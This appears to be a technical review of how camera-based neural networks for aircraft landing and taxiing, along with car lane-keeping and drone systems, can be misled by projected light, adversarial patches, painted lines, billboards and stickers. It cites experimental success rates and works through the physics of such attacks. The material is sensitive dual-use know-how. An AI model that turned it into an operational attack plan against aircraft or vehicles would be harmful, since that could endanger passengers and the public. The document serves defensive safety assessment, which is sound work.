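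Some causes of failure were easy to find. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also failed where another runway crossed the test runway and interrupted its centreline and edge markings. At these crossings, the aircraft typically ended up about 30 metres beyond the permitted limit.

The erratic results on cloudless afternoons were harder to explain, because the images were bright and clear. The researchers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow came into view shortly after noon and moved across the picture during the afternoon. When they reran the test with shadows switched off in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

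The shadow is the TaxiNet result most relevant to projected light, because it changes the brightness of the pavement without touching any paint, and this was enough to cause errors in the network's output. Unlike an attacker's pattern, though, the shadow has a shape that nobody designed. It also travels with the aircraft, so it stays in much the same part of the picture and can cause a lasting error. A pattern at a fixed spot on the ground would move out of the picture as the aircraft rolled past.

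The researchers originally also varied the position and appearance of a tyre mark drawn onto the simulated runway, but they dropped it because it had a negligible effect on TaxiNet. They mention this only in a footnote, without figures. The result is mildly reassuring about ordinary rubber deposits, but it is weak evidence about adversarial patches, which are designed to mislead the network.

The team then trained new versions of the network on sets of simulated images as large as the original one.

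| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New set, conditions chosen at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, conditions spread evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, with more images from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

With the first two new training sets, performance no longer depended on time of day or cloud, and shadows no longer caused trouble. But even the network given extra training at the crossing still usually strayed several metres from the centreline there, and it did worse than the other two new versions on the rest of the runway.

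Adding images to an existing set could also make the network worse. When the researchers added 20 per cent more images of the crossing to the randomly chosen set and trained the network further, the share of successful runs fell from 82 to 73 per cent. Adding the same number of general images instead raised it from 82 to 85 per cent. Repairing one known weakness can thus create others, a concern for anyone hoping to train a network against a list of known attacks. The researchers say that a failure rate of 14 per cent is far too high for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a simple prototype that nobody intends to deploy.

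### A simulated approach to Ann Arbor

The tests described above involve an aircraft on the ground. Shoouri and colleagues studied a simulated twin-engined Beechcraft Baron approaching a runway at Ann Arbor, Michigan.

They wrote five requirements in temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over a period of time:

- The forward speed stays between 5 knots below and 10 knots above 1.3 times the stall speed.
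- The sideways speed stays below 3 knots.
- The aircraft never climbs, and never descends at more than twice the normal rate.
- It stays within 2 degrees of the centreline, measured from a point about 3 kilometres beyond the threshold.
- It stays within about 0.7 degrees of the 3-degree glide path, with some allowance for where it touches down.

All five requirements apply until the aircraft is about 5 metres above the ground. The team checked them against recordings of two real flights, by an airliner and a small Cessna. Both flights broke the speed requirement at some point, which the team attributes to noisy data and its own rough choice of limits. Breaking a requirement therefore doesn't necessarily mean a crash or even a bad landing.

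A falsification tool called Breach then varied the starting conditions and disturbances within set bounds to search for runs that broke a requirement. The first tests added noise to the aircraft's true position and attitude to find how large an error the controller could tolerate. The next tests used estimates from the camera over the last 800 metres. The aircraft met all five requirements when it started on the glide path.

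The network did less well from other starting points. The tests covered a grid of 441 offsets, up to 10 metres to either side and up to 10 metres above or below the glide path. When given its true position, the aircraft met the requirements over a band about 13 metres wide and 17 metres high. With the camera, the band shrank to about 10 by 13 metres. In most failures, the aircraft exceeded the limit on sideways or vertical speed as it steered quickly back to its path. The edge of the band was also blurred because the camera's errors were hard to predict.

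This result measures how much ordinary estimation errors reduce the margin under very favourable conditions. The simulation had no wind, one runway and a familiar scene. The software located the runway corners by matching each new image with stored pictures of the same runway from the same simulator. Breach varied the noise and the starting position but not the runway's appearance, so the study did not test natural or hostile changes to the scene. It is evidence that a landing controller can tolerate some error in its position estimate, but it is still unknown how large an error a false pattern would cause in the matching step.

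### Attacks on approach images

In *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024) attacked images from the approach. Their network uses a LARD image to estimate the distance along the track, the vertical and sideways path angles, and the aircraft's yaw, pitch and roll. They altered the pixels with seven published attack algorithms and measured the average error over all six quantities.

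Without any of the team's protective measures, the network's error under attack was 52.5 per cent on synthetic images and 59.1 per cent on real ones. The paper gives no error for this unprotected version on clean images, so the exact increase is unknown. On clean images, eight other methods the team tested had errors of 22.8 to 29.5 per cent for synthetic images and 31.9 to 37.6 per cent for real ones. If the unprotected network was about as accurate as these, the attacks multiplied its error by between 1.6 and 2.3.

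With all its protective measures, including training on attacked images, the team's network lost much less accuracy. Attacks raised its error from 19.5 to 21.4 per cent on synthetic images and from 26.3 to 29 per cent on real ones. But the test attacks came from the same algorithms that produced the attacked training images, so an unfamiliar attack could do more harm.

These percentages cannot be converted into metres of cross-track error because they combine a distance with five angles. The tests also had no controller and treated each image separately, and all seven attacks were digital. The paper supports the narrower conclusion that networks trained on approach images are sensitive to calculated pixel changes, as Julian and colleagues found with TaxiNet.

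In the same study, every method tested on clean images had errors 6.8 to 10 percentage points larger on real footage than on synthetic images. TaxiNet's closed-loop results and those from Ann Arbor all come from rendered scenes, so the same systems could well be less accurate on a real runway, even if nobody has tampered with it.

### Later work

Later researchers still use TaxiNet as a test case, often to prove properties of the whole system. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) simplifies the task by sorting the network's outputs into five bands of sideways position and three of heading. An aircraft is in the error state when it is more than 8 metres from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off heading. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a similar taxiing task with a larger network, which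 receives colour images of 240 by 320 pixels instead of 128 brightness values.

These papers are hard to compare because they use different limits for failure. An aircraft taxiing 5 metres from the centreline breaks Boeing's requirement by a wide margin but stays within the 8-metre limit used in 2025 and the 10-metre limit used by Julian and colleagues. A failure rate for TaxiNet therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which limit was used.

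Akinwande and colleagues verify TinyTaxiNet, a small runway-following network, in closed loop using a learned world model, which is a second network trained to reproduce the camera image from each position. This lets them analyse many positions without rendering each one in a flight simulator. However, the resulting guarantee can cover only the kinds of image that the world model produces. If that model was trained on ordinary runways, the guarantee does not cover a false pattern on the pavement.

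Bougacha and colleagues note that some recent landing studies cover the whole chain from runway detection to guidance, and some use closed-loop simulation. Most depend on proprietary data or a single simulator, which makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the tests or add an attack.

*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) examines a whole landing pipeline, not only its neural network. The network proposes several candidate runways, each with keypoints and a confidence score. The software selects the candidate with the highest score, provided it exceeds a threshold, and uses its keypoints to estimate the pose. A small change in the image can cause the software to select a different candidate, which changes all the keypoints at once, so it matters that the stages are tested together. The disturbances are geometric transformations, which rearrange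 the existing picture without adding a false line or mark to the scene.

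## What can projected light do to a landing camera?

A projector can change how bright the pavement looks, as the aircraft's own shadow did in the TaxiNet tests, but it can only add light. How much of that light the camera detects depends on the daylight, the surface and the exposure. Researchers have tested projection attacks on road signs, cars, pedestrians and household objects, mostly in dim light and from roughly in front. A landing camera usually works in daylight and sees the pavement at a very shallow angle.

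### How a projected pattern enters the image

Call the ambient light on a patch of pavement A and the projected light P. The pavement reflects a fraction ρ of both, and the camera's exposure multiplies the result by a factor k. The recorded brightness is then roughly

I = kρ(A + P)

Projected light brightens a surface by the proportion P/A, where P is the projected light reaching the surface and A is the ambient light. A projection that doubles the brightness of a surface in a dim room adds only 1 per cent where the ambient light is a hundred times stronger.

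Although the reflectance ρ cancels out of this proportion, the absolute change, kρP, still depends on it. On a dark surface, the pattern therefore differs little from the background and can be lost in the camera's noise. A red surface reflects little blue or green light, so almost anything projected onto it looks reddish.

*VIPA* (Han, Deng and Huang, 2026) extends this model to include the blur of the projector's optics, the angle between light and surface, and the camera's tone curve. It then clamps the result between black and white, because a camera cannot record anything brighter than its maximum. White runway paint in strong sun may already be near that maximum, in which case extra light changes nothing.

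A projector also cannot remove light. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a disadvantage compared with printed patches, and also that the object's own colour always shows through. The disturbances that defeated TaxiNet seemed to darken the runway's edge lines. Projected light cannot do that, and can only make the lines stand out less by brightening the pavement around them.

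Imitating a painted line is hard in daylight for a similar reason. Suppose white paint reflects four times as much light as the pavement beside it. If the pavement has reflectance ρ and receives ambient light A, a stripe of projected light P matches the paint when ρ(A + P) = 4ρA, or P = 3A. In full sun, the projector would have to light the stripe three times as strongly as the sun does. Other attacks may need less light, because an adversarial pattern need not look like paint to mislead a network.

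### A stop sign in five levels of light

*SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2021) measured how quickly ambient light weakens a projection attack. The name stands for short-lived adversarial perturbations, so called because an attacker can switch the projection off and leave no trace.

The team projected a range of colours onto a real stop sign, recorded what a camera saw, and trained a small neural network to predict the recorded colour from the colours of the surface and the projection. They did not measure reflectance, ambient light and exposure separately. The network's predictions were less than 1 per cent off in each colour channel. With this model they could calculate which projection would most reduce another network's confidence that the sign was a stop sign.

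They tested the results indoors at ambient light levels from 120 to 600 lux, a measure of the light falling on each square metre. They put an office at about 500 lux and a sunny day at about 18,000. Two of the target networks, Yolov3 and Mask R-CNN, search a whole picture for objects, while the other two recognise signs in close-up crops. The table gives the share of video frames in which each network failed to identify the stop sign.

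| Ambient light | Yolov3 | Mask R-CNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100% | 97.1% | 99.96% | 100% |
| 300 lux | 96.5% | 14.0% | 56.5% | 99.8% |
| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.4% | 12.8% | 69.1% |

In a separate test in the same paper, the rates for the two sign recognisers at 600 lux were even lower, at 7.2 and 57.5 per cent. Mask R-CNN was the most resistant, sometimes recognising a stop sign by its octagonal outline alone, which the projection left intact.

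The team then drove a car towards the sign at 10 to 15 kilometres an hour on a private road, shortly before sunset, with about 120 lux on the sign. They reused the indoor projections. Both sign recognisers failed in every frame, and the two detectors failed in more than 77 per cent. The car's headlights made no noticeable difference, although the team expected main beams to weaken the attack.

Patterns calculated for one network sometimes worked on another. At 120 lux, those made for either of the two detectors also hid the sign from Google's commercial image recognition service in every frame sampled. At 600 lux they did so in only 24 and 17 per cent of frames. The patterns made for Yolov3 had no effect on Gtsrb-CNN at 120 lux. Keeping a landing network secret may therefore not protect it from patterns designed on a substitute, though an attacker could not rely on those patterns working.

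These results are for traffic signs, which Lovisotto and colleagues note are easier to attack than other objects because they reflect so much light. The attack also made the sign vanish rather than appear somewhere else. The equivalent on an approach is a missing runway, which the landing system can detect.

### Pulling a tracker away from its object

An attack that shifts an object's apparent position would be more worrying for a landing. *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates one, AttrackZone, against Siamese trackers, which follow an object by looking in each new frame for the part that most resembles it. The team projected faint noise onto surfaces around a vehicle or pedestrian, which moved the tracker's box away from the object and towards a place they had chosen. They discarded any pattern whose effect a Kalman filter would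 have corrected.

In real-world trials, 89 per cent of the attacks prepared in advance succeeded, as did 80.8 per cent of those calculated during the drive. The samples were small, with nine prepared attacks for each of three trackers and 22 calculated during the drive. Half of the prepared attacks that failed did so because other light, such as the tail lights of the car in front, washed out the noise. The rest failed because the scene had changed since the team prepared the attack, for example because a car drove past.

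An attack counted as a success if the box no longer touched its original area or if it reached the middle of the picture, depending on the attack's goal. Both criteria are coarse compared with a bias of 2.5 metres on a runway. In a system like Daedalean's, the box only determines which part of the picture the second network measures. A box that moved as far as in these trials would probably cut off part of the runway, and the measurement would more likely be poor or missing than simply shifted sideways.

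AttrackZone also needs a large area to project onto. In the successful real-world attacks, the noise covered an average of about 62 per cent of the camera's picture. Muller and colleagues point out that flat, open fields offer few surfaces to project onto, and an airport is mostly flat and open. In the earlier example, with the aircraft 60 metres up and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 45-metre-wide runway is only about 106 pixels wide at the threshold. Muller and colleagues also name daylight as a limit, and they ran their street tests at night.

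### Curved surfaces and patterns learned on the spot

Later experiments solved some of the practical difficulties but still depended on dim light. Zhou, Yan and Liu (2024), in *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, added a correction for how a pattern bends on a curved surface. They tested it indoors on a one-tenth-scale model car and report success rates of up to 100 per cent in low light.

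That figure applies to the best combination of distance and angle. Averaged over the viewing angles at one distance, Yolov3 missed the car in 59 per cent of frames at 100 lux, 31 per cent at 200 and 23 per cent at 500, and never missed it without the projection. Mask R-CNN missed the car in 46 per cent of frames at 100 lux, compared with 26 per cent without the projection. At 500 lux, it missed the car in fewer frames with the projection (18 per cent) than without it (25 per cent). The attack was also weaker at angles where the pattern filled less of the camera's view.

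Attackers usually compute a pattern digitally, but it may work less well in the real world. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) found that patterns inserted into digital images lowered the average confidence of two detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, while the same patterns printed as stickers lowered it only to 0.90. Their method, PAPLA, improves the pattern while a projector and a camera face the real object, so the actual light and surface influence every step.

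In a test on six cups that differed only in colour, the projection lowered the detector's confidence by 100 per cent on white, light grey and yellow, 78 per cent on green, 46 per cent on orange and 45 per cent on blue. In a separate test on a model car, the median drop was 45 per cent with the camera straight in front, but 11 and 6 per cent with the camera 20 degrees to either side.

Biton and colleagues conclude that their patterns are robust to different lighting, which seems to contradict the stop sign results, but their evidence is poor. The median drop shrank as the light increased, from 12.7 per cent at 100 lux to 10.6 at 200 and 8.9 at 400. The trend was not statistically significant, but the range of light levels was narrow, and the brightest was still dimmer than an ordinary office.

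Distance had a much stronger effect. The median drop rose from under 1 per cent at the closest camera position to 77 per cent at the furthest. Just beyond that position, however, the detector could not find the model car even without a pattern, so it was probably already close to failing at the furthest position. It may be similarly easy to make a landing system miss a distant runway.

Outdoors, the confidence for a parked car fell from 0.95 to zero and for a stop sign from 0.95 to 0.39. The team says PAPLA does not work on moving objects and produces conspicuous patterns. A runway is stationary, but a landing camera moves toward it, and PAPLA needs a camera watching the scene while the pattern improves.

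The experiment by Kusakabe and colleagues comes closer to a landing system's task because it targeted networks that estimate distances from a single image. In a one-twelfth-scale indoor scene, projected patterns made parts of a locker and other furniture merge with the background in the estimated depth map. A pattern designed in simulation lost much of its effect in the real scene, so the team designed patterns by trial and error in the scene itself. From the settings they report, each search took roughly 24,000 to 54,000 trial projections. This was possible because the scene was still and the team could read the network's output after every projection. An attacker could not repeat an aircraft's approach that often, but might rehearse on a substitute.

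### A moving camera

All these methods prepare a pattern for a limited set of views. *VIPA*, published in November 2026, tries to remove that restriction. Han and colleagues photographed an object from 18 viewpoints while projecting test images onto it, built a simulation from the photographs, and searched for one pattern that worked from all the viewpoints. They tested it from 20 randomly chosen positions and report higher success rates than earlier methods. The pattern also fooled several classifiers. Changing the viewpoint is therefore weaker protection than the older experiments suggest.

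On an approach, however, the change in size is larger than the change in angle. Between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the threshold, the stretch evaluated in the Florida tests, the runway grows almost sevenfold in the picture. An aircraft flying at 70 metres a second covers this distance in about 45 seconds, or 270 images at Daedalean's rate of six a second. To cause a lasting sideways error, a pattern would have to push the estimate in the same direction in most of the images the filter uses. The classifiers in *VIPA* only named the object, so the experiment did not measure errors in position.

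Projected light can also do harm by slowing a network down, even if it doesn't change what the network detects. *Beyond Crash* (2026), a study of attacks on self-driving cars, cites work in which projected patterns made a detector slower. The Daedalean prototype's slow detector already lost the runway in hard turns, and further delay would probably make this happen more often.

### Daylight on dark pavement

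Sunlight is the strongest obstacle to a projection attack on a runway. A sunny day is about 30 times brighter than the brightest setting in the stop sign experiment and 150 times brighter than the setting in which the attack nearly always worked. The same projection's contrast, P/A, falls by the same factors. Lovisotto and colleagues expect daytime attacks to work only in poor light, below about 400 lux.

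The Daedalean prototype's operating limits exclude operation when the sun is low but do not set a minimum light level, and dark cloud can make a runway dim well before sunset. A designer could fix this by measuring the light and withdrawing guidance when the light is too low.

Pavement is also harder to project onto than a traffic sign or a white cup. Asphalt is dark, and the rubber that tyres leave in the touchdown zone is darker still. The pavement's rough texture breaks up fine detail in the projected pattern. The cup results suggest that these properties would weaken a pattern, but none of the experiments described here used a runway surface, and the amount of weakening would depend on the camera's noise and exposure.

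The effect of projected light is harder to predict on wet pavement. A dry, rough surface scatters light in all directions, whereas a film of water reflects much of it like a mirror. The camera may therefore receive much less of the light or much more, depending on where it comes from. Reflections of the sky and ordinary lights also make a wet runway harder for the network to interpret, so tests on dry surfaces would not show what projected light can do on wet ones.

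### The view from 3 degrees

From a 3-degree approach path, a marking of length L along the runway looks only as tall as an upright object of height

L × sin 3° ≈ 0.05 L

so 20 metres of pavement look about 1 metre tall. This is why painted runway markings are so long.

The shallow viewing angle severely compresses a projected pattern along the runway. From 60 metres up, with the same focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 10-metre square at the aiming point is about 17 pixels wide and less than 1 pixel high. From 15 metres up, it is about 70 pixels wide and between 3 and 4 high. Any detail along the runway merges into a few rows of pixels, and shrinking the image for the network removes still more. The noise-like patterns in *VIPA* and AttrackZone depend on such detail. However, the shallow angle hardly affects widths across the runway, so it does not rule out every kind of false mark.

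A landing camera views the pavement at about 87 degrees from straight on, far outside the range tested in the experiments. Lovisotto and colleagues filmed the sign from up to 30 degrees to either side of straight on, and the two later car experiments used up to 20 degrees. PAPLA lost most of its effect by 20 degrees, although that result may not apply to a pattern designed for a shallow view.

The same factor weakens light that reaches the runway at a low angle. A beam that meets the pavement at 3 degrees spreads over about 20 times the area it would cover head-on, so each square metre receives about a twentieth of the light. Beams also usually widen with distance, which weakens the light further. The projectors in the road experiments stood close to small targets and faced them directly.

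### Exposure and runway lights at night

In darkness, A becomes very small, which removes the main obstacle. The camera also compensates for low light by automatically lengthening its exposure. In the stop sign experiment, the exposure rose from 9 milliseconds at 600 lux to 33 milliseconds at 120 lux. A longer exposure raises k in the formula, which brightens the projected pattern along with everything else.

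When a runway is in use at night, its edge lights appear as bright points that do not depend on the reflectance of the pavement. A system that measured their positions would rely less on the surface, so light projected onto the pavement would affect it less directly. A short camera exposure keeps the edge lights from turning into large white blobs and darkens the pavement, along with any faint pattern on it. It also darkens the painted markings, so designers have to choose whether the system should rely on the lights or the markings.

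The aircraft's landing lights add to A near the ground but contribute little from higher up. Runway paint often contains small glass beads that reflect light back towards its source, so the landing lights brighten the real markings more than they brighten bare pavement.

If projected light creates a bright area on the pavement, the camera's automatic exposure control may shorten the exposure, which darkens the rest of the image. The landing system would then probably fail to detect the runway rather than misjudge its position, because the darkening does not move any edges. Engineers can reduce the effect by setting the exposure from the region around the runway and limiting how fast the exposure changes.

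None of the projection experiments described here included runway lights or a landing camera's exposure control, and the daylight images in the LARD datasets don't cover night conditions. A developer who wants approval for night landings would therefore need separate tests, because the protection that daylight provides would be absent.

### Light aimed at the camera or the cockpit

A light that shines directly into the lens can look far brighter than the runway, even if the source is fairly weak, because the light does not have to reflect off the pavement first. It saturates part of the sensor and spreads glare across the rest of the picture. This dazzle hides the runway edges without creating false ones a few metres away, so the network should stop detecting the runway.

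Dazzling a pilot is a known danger, and specific laws address it. In one respect it is worse than dazzling the camera, because it can disable the pilot who would otherwise notice wrong guidance. A landing system should therefore not assume that the pilot can see whenever the weather is clear.

Some light sources do carry a pattern. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) presents an infrared display that interferes with traffic sign recognition. Some vehicle cameras record infrared light, which people cannot see, so a pilot looking at the same scene would notice nothing. The display shines directly into the camera's view, so it does not need a reflecting surface as a projection does. An infrared-blocking filter on the landing camera would stop this method.

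Stray reflections inside a lens are another exception. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used lens flare to place a false image in a camera's picture and mislead an image classifier. Such an image is not on the ground, and it would not normally move through the picture as a runway marking does during descent.

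## Can altered signs and ground markings steer a machine that sees by camera?

Sunlight washes out projected light, but it makes paint and printed patterns easier to see. Researchers have used such patterns to steer cars out of their lanes and to draw drones towards a person on the ground. Most of the car studies date from 2019 to 2022, and the software they tested is now several years out of date. How far their results apply to a landing aircraft depends first on which signs and markings its landing system uses.

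### Signs are mainly for taxiing

Airport signs stand beside taxiways and runways, and crews read them mainly on the ground. Red signs with white lettering mark places an aircraft may not pass without permission, such as the entrance to a runway. Yellow and black signs name the taxiway the aircraft is on or point the way to others. Even with no computer involved, a crew that misreads a sign may take a wrong turn or enter a runway in use.

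On approach, pilots look at the runway's edges, threshold stripes, aiming point markings and, at night, lights. A large painted number gives the runway's direction in tens of degrees, and a letter beside it distinguishes parallel runways.

According to their published descriptions, none of the landing and taxiing systems covered so far reads signs or the painted runway number. They use the runway's outline, symmetry or corners, except for TaxiNet, which uses the whole picture. Airbus says its new application analyses runway features, which may or may not include the number.

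Future systems may well read text. At Vero Beach, where a parallel runway kept the Daedalean prototype from locking onto the correct one, the system could have used the painted numbers to tell the two apart. An automatic taxiing system might read signs to confirm its route. A false runway number could then make the software reject the correct runway or accept the one next to it, and a false taxiway sign could send the aircraft to the wrong part of the airport. In both cases the system would misidentify the runway or taxiway, rather than drift gradually off the centreline. The danger is greatest if text can override all other information, as it did for the simulated drone that selected the crowded roof. A designer can avoid this by using signs only to confirm a position already determined from the map and other sensors.

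### A billboard in the picture

A sign can also affect a network that does not identify signs. If the network converts the whole picture directly into a steering command, anything in the picture, including a roadside advertisement, may influence that command.

In 2019, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues attacked a network of this kind in CARLA, a driving simulator (*Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards*). The network used a small camera image, the car's speed and a route command to control steering and speed. The billboard used its own camera to estimate the approaching car's position and adjusted its video as the car moved. The attack was white-box, meaning the team needed the network's internals to calculate the images. They randomly varied the light, blur and viewpoint during the calculation so that the images would not depend on one exact view.

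The billboard made a car on a straight road turn onto the wrong side. When the team repeated the run in heavy rain and traffic, the car hit another car and a two-wheeler. In another scenario, a car that should have turned right drove straight on towards the billboard, and did so again at dusk. A single still image was enough to prevent the right turn, but making the car leave the straight road required a changing sequence of images. The paper gives no success rate over many runs, so it is unclear how reliable the attack was even in the simulator.

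In 2020, Kong, Guo and colleagues tested a printed sign on a real road for *PhysGAN*, again with full access to the steering network. The sign looked almost the same as an ordinary advertisement. They filmed drives past it at about 32 kilometres an hour, starting 21 metres away, and later ran the videos through the network.

With the two original advertisements, the steering error never exceeded 2.2 degrees. With the altered versions, it averaged 3.2 and 1.3 degrees over the first ten frames and 11.2 and 8.3 degrees over the last ten, when the sign filled more of the picture. The largest error was 19.17 degrees, in the last frame. The paper's summary calls this an average, but the frame-by-frame results show that it was the error in a single frame. The two altered advertisements pushed the steering in opposite directions because the method maximises the size of the error without regard to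 its direction.

The recorded drives were not a closed-loop test, because the network's errors could not move the car. Kong and colleagues therefore had a driver travel at 8 kilometres an hour and steer according to the calculated errors, with one second of driving for each frame. The car reached the kerb after 10 seconds and strayed up to 1.5 metres from its path, compared with 0.47 metres for the unaltered sign. This only roughly imitates a self-driving car, which would correct its steering many times a second.

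In the digital scenes that Kong and colleagues used, the sign filled between 0.4 and 8 per cent of the picture. An airport sign looks far smaller from an approaching aircraft. At 845 metres, with the focal length of 2,000 pixels assumed earlier, a sign 1 metre high and 3 metres wide is about 2 pixels by 7. Even in a cut-out of 128 by 128 pixels, like the one Daedalean uses, it would fill only about 0.1 per cent.

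An aircraft gets much closer to signs once it is on the ground. TaxiNet, like the car networks, has no separate step that measures the runway. It keeps only the brightest pixels from each square of the picture, so a small bright object could determine the value for a whole square. None of the TaxiNet tests described earlier put a sign or an adversarial patch beside the runway, so the size of any effect is unknown.

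### Black lines on a simulated road

Ground markings are closer to the landing problem because they lie on the surface the system measures. In *Attacking vision-based perception in end-to-end autonomous driving models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2020) painted black lines on roads in the CARLA driving simulator, where two networks steered a car directly from camera images. The team ran the simulation repeatedly, recorded how much each pattern changed the driving, and used a search program to choose the next pattern. The search did not use the networks' internals.

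Right turns were the easiest to disrupt. In the most effective search, 95 per cent of 600 runs ended in a collision when the car was supposed to turn right, compared with 7.5 per cent on a straight road. The straight-road result depended heavily on what the search was set to maximise, so the lower figure may not be reassuring for aircraft, which land in a straight line.

When the program scored patterns by adding up the steering angles, 99 per cent of the runs on the straight road were safe. The car tended to swerve and then correct itself, so the angles cancelled out and the sum did not distinguish effective patterns from ineffective ones. When the program added up the differences from normal steering, regardless of direction, 77 per cent of the runs took the car into the opposite lane. Anyone testing a landing system against false markings could make the same mistake and conclude that the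 system is robust because a poor search found no effective pattern.

Boloor and colleagues also looked at which parts of the image the network responded to most strongly. On a normal right turn, this was the curve of the double yellow line. With the black lines present, the network responded most strongly to them instead, much as it did to a kerb on a left turn, and the car steered left instead of right. The researchers suggest that the network treated the lines as a kerb, but they base this on one image for each situation.

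Sending the car along a chosen route was much harder than making it fail. An attempt succeeded only if the car took a different exit from a junction without hitting anything or breaking a traffic rule. Between 0 and 25.9 per cent of attempts succeeded, depending on the exit. The same may be true of runways, where a marking that confuses the system is probably easier to find than one that moves the aircraft a set distance to one side.

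The black lines in CARLA came from hundreds of trials, unlike the ordinary tyre mark that had a negligible effect on TaxiNet.

### Stickers in front of a Tesla

In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues attacked a production car, a Tesla Model S with software from 2018. The team came from two universities and Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent. They first reverse-engineered the car's software to find the lane detector's input image and output lane map. Without working out the detector's internals, they searched by trial and error for small marks that it would report as a lane line but a driver would probably overlook. They then put matching stickers on a road.

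At a crossroads where the real lane lines stopped, the car was steering itself at an average of more than 40 kilometres an hour when it followed the false line of stickers into the oncoming lane and ended up 5.1 metres off course. The stickers registered as a lane in bright and dark surroundings.

Jing and colleagues argue that a driver would not have had time to react, because the swerve took only 0.918 seconds. That figure is doubtful, because moving 5.1 metres sideways in that time requires an acceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres can provide. The swerve probably took longer, so an attentive driver might have had time to stop it.

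The lane detector worked well, but it was so sensitive to faint lines that it also detected small stickers as lines. A landing system needs to recognise faint lines too, because runway markings wear away and get covered by rubber. The more sensitive it is to them, the more easily it will mistake a mark that does not belong there for a real one.

Tesla confirmed that the stickers could change the car's behaviour. It said drivers must pay full attention while the car steers itself, and did not mention any plan to fix the problem.

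### A patch among real lane lines

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) targeted OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, with an adversarial patch that looked like a dirty road repair. They chose roads with intact lane lines rather than a crossroads without them, where lane-keeping software is not really meant to work. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the software, which could be gained by buying or renting the same car.

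As with an aircraft, a patch must mislead the car's detector in many images in a row. The steering wheel can turn only slightly between images, so at 72 kilometres an hour a single bad image moves the car by at most 0.3 millimetres. Each error also moves the car, which changes its next view of the patch. Sato and colleagues handled this by predicting the car's movement and redrawing the camera image from each new position.

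The team tested the attack in 80 scenarios based on recordings of real drives. An attack succeeded if it pushed the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, which the team took as a driver's average reaction time. On a motorway this meant a shift of 0.735 metres. At least 97.5 per cent of the attacks succeeded, and they took less than a second on average.

Sato and colleagues tested printed patches in a miniature scene under 12 lighting conditions. For the road test, instead of driving over a real patch, they fed false lane readings from a simulation directly into OpenPilot, running on a Toyota Camry. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs with the false readings and in none of the ten runs without them. The road test shows how the car behaves once the lane detector is wrong, but not that a patch on a real road would make the detector wrong for long enough.

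The car's safety features did not prevent any of the collisions. Emergency braking never came on, and the collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The lane departure warning did not sound because it used the same lane detector as the steering. A landing system could have the same flaw if its alarm gets the runway position from the network it is supposed to check.

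### Four ways to find a lane

How a network represents a lane affects how easily a false marking can mislead it. In *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper from April 2022, Sato and Chen compared four approaches. A segmentation network classifies each pixel as lane line or background. A row-wise network locates one point for each line in each row of the image. A curve-fitting network describes each line by the few numbers that define a smooth curve, and an anchor-based network starts with straight candidate lines and adjusts them.

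They tested one network of each type in 40 simulated motorway scenarios, using OpenPilot's steering. An attack succeeded if it moved the car at least 0.735 metres in the intended direction within 2.5 seconds. The column for runs without an attack shows how often the car strayed that far from the original human driver's path.

| Type of network | No attack | Patch, white-box | Patch, black-box | Painted line, black-box |
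|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 30% | 78% | 43% | 58% |
| Row-wise | 25% | 75% | 50% | 83% |
| Curve-fitting | 5% | 48% | 25% | 30% |
| Anchor-based | 20% | 78% | 53% | 90% |

A plain painted line, found without access to the network's internals, was more effective than the white-box patch against two of the four networks. However, three of the networks drove poorly even without an attack, so the results are better evidence of how the networks differ than of the danger to a well-tuned car.

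The curve-fitting network was the most resistant, although it was also the least accurate on a standard lane detection test, scoring 88.6 per cent compared with 95.6 to 96.5 per cent for the others. Its apparent resistance was partly due to the difficulty of designing an attack for it. Lines designed for it moved the car to one side or the other in 48 per cent of scenarios, but lines designed for the anchor-based network moved a car using the curve-fitting network in 90 per cent. As with the black lines in CARLA, a low success rate may only mean that the search missed the patterns that work.

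Daedalean's second network is somewhat like curve fitting because it describes the whole runway with six numbers. Such an output cannot bend around a single mark, which may help. But the comparison includes only one network of each type, and the networks differ in other ways, so it does not prove that the type of output caused the difference.

Sato and Chen suggest that Tesla and the makers of OpenPilot deliberately chose types of lane detector that resist attacks with painted lines, but they offer no evidence of the companies' reasons. In 2022, they knew of no production car with a specific defence against such attacks.

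### Drones that land or follow by camera

Some drones land by finding a printed marker of known size and calculating their position from its place and size in the camera image. The same geometry applies to a runway of known width. In *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023) simulated a drone landing on a moving vehicle and made the drone land in the wrong place by showing it the marker in a false position.

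This attack was digital rather than physical. The attacker had broken into the drone's data connections and could replace both the camera images and the readings of its other sensors. Khazraei and colleagues explain that changing the images alone would probably have set off the drone's alarm, because the satellite and motion sensors would have recorded the resulting movement. They therefore changed all the readings together and let the false position drift gradually, along a path the drone could physically have followed. An attacker who can only alter the marker on the ground has no control over the other sensors.

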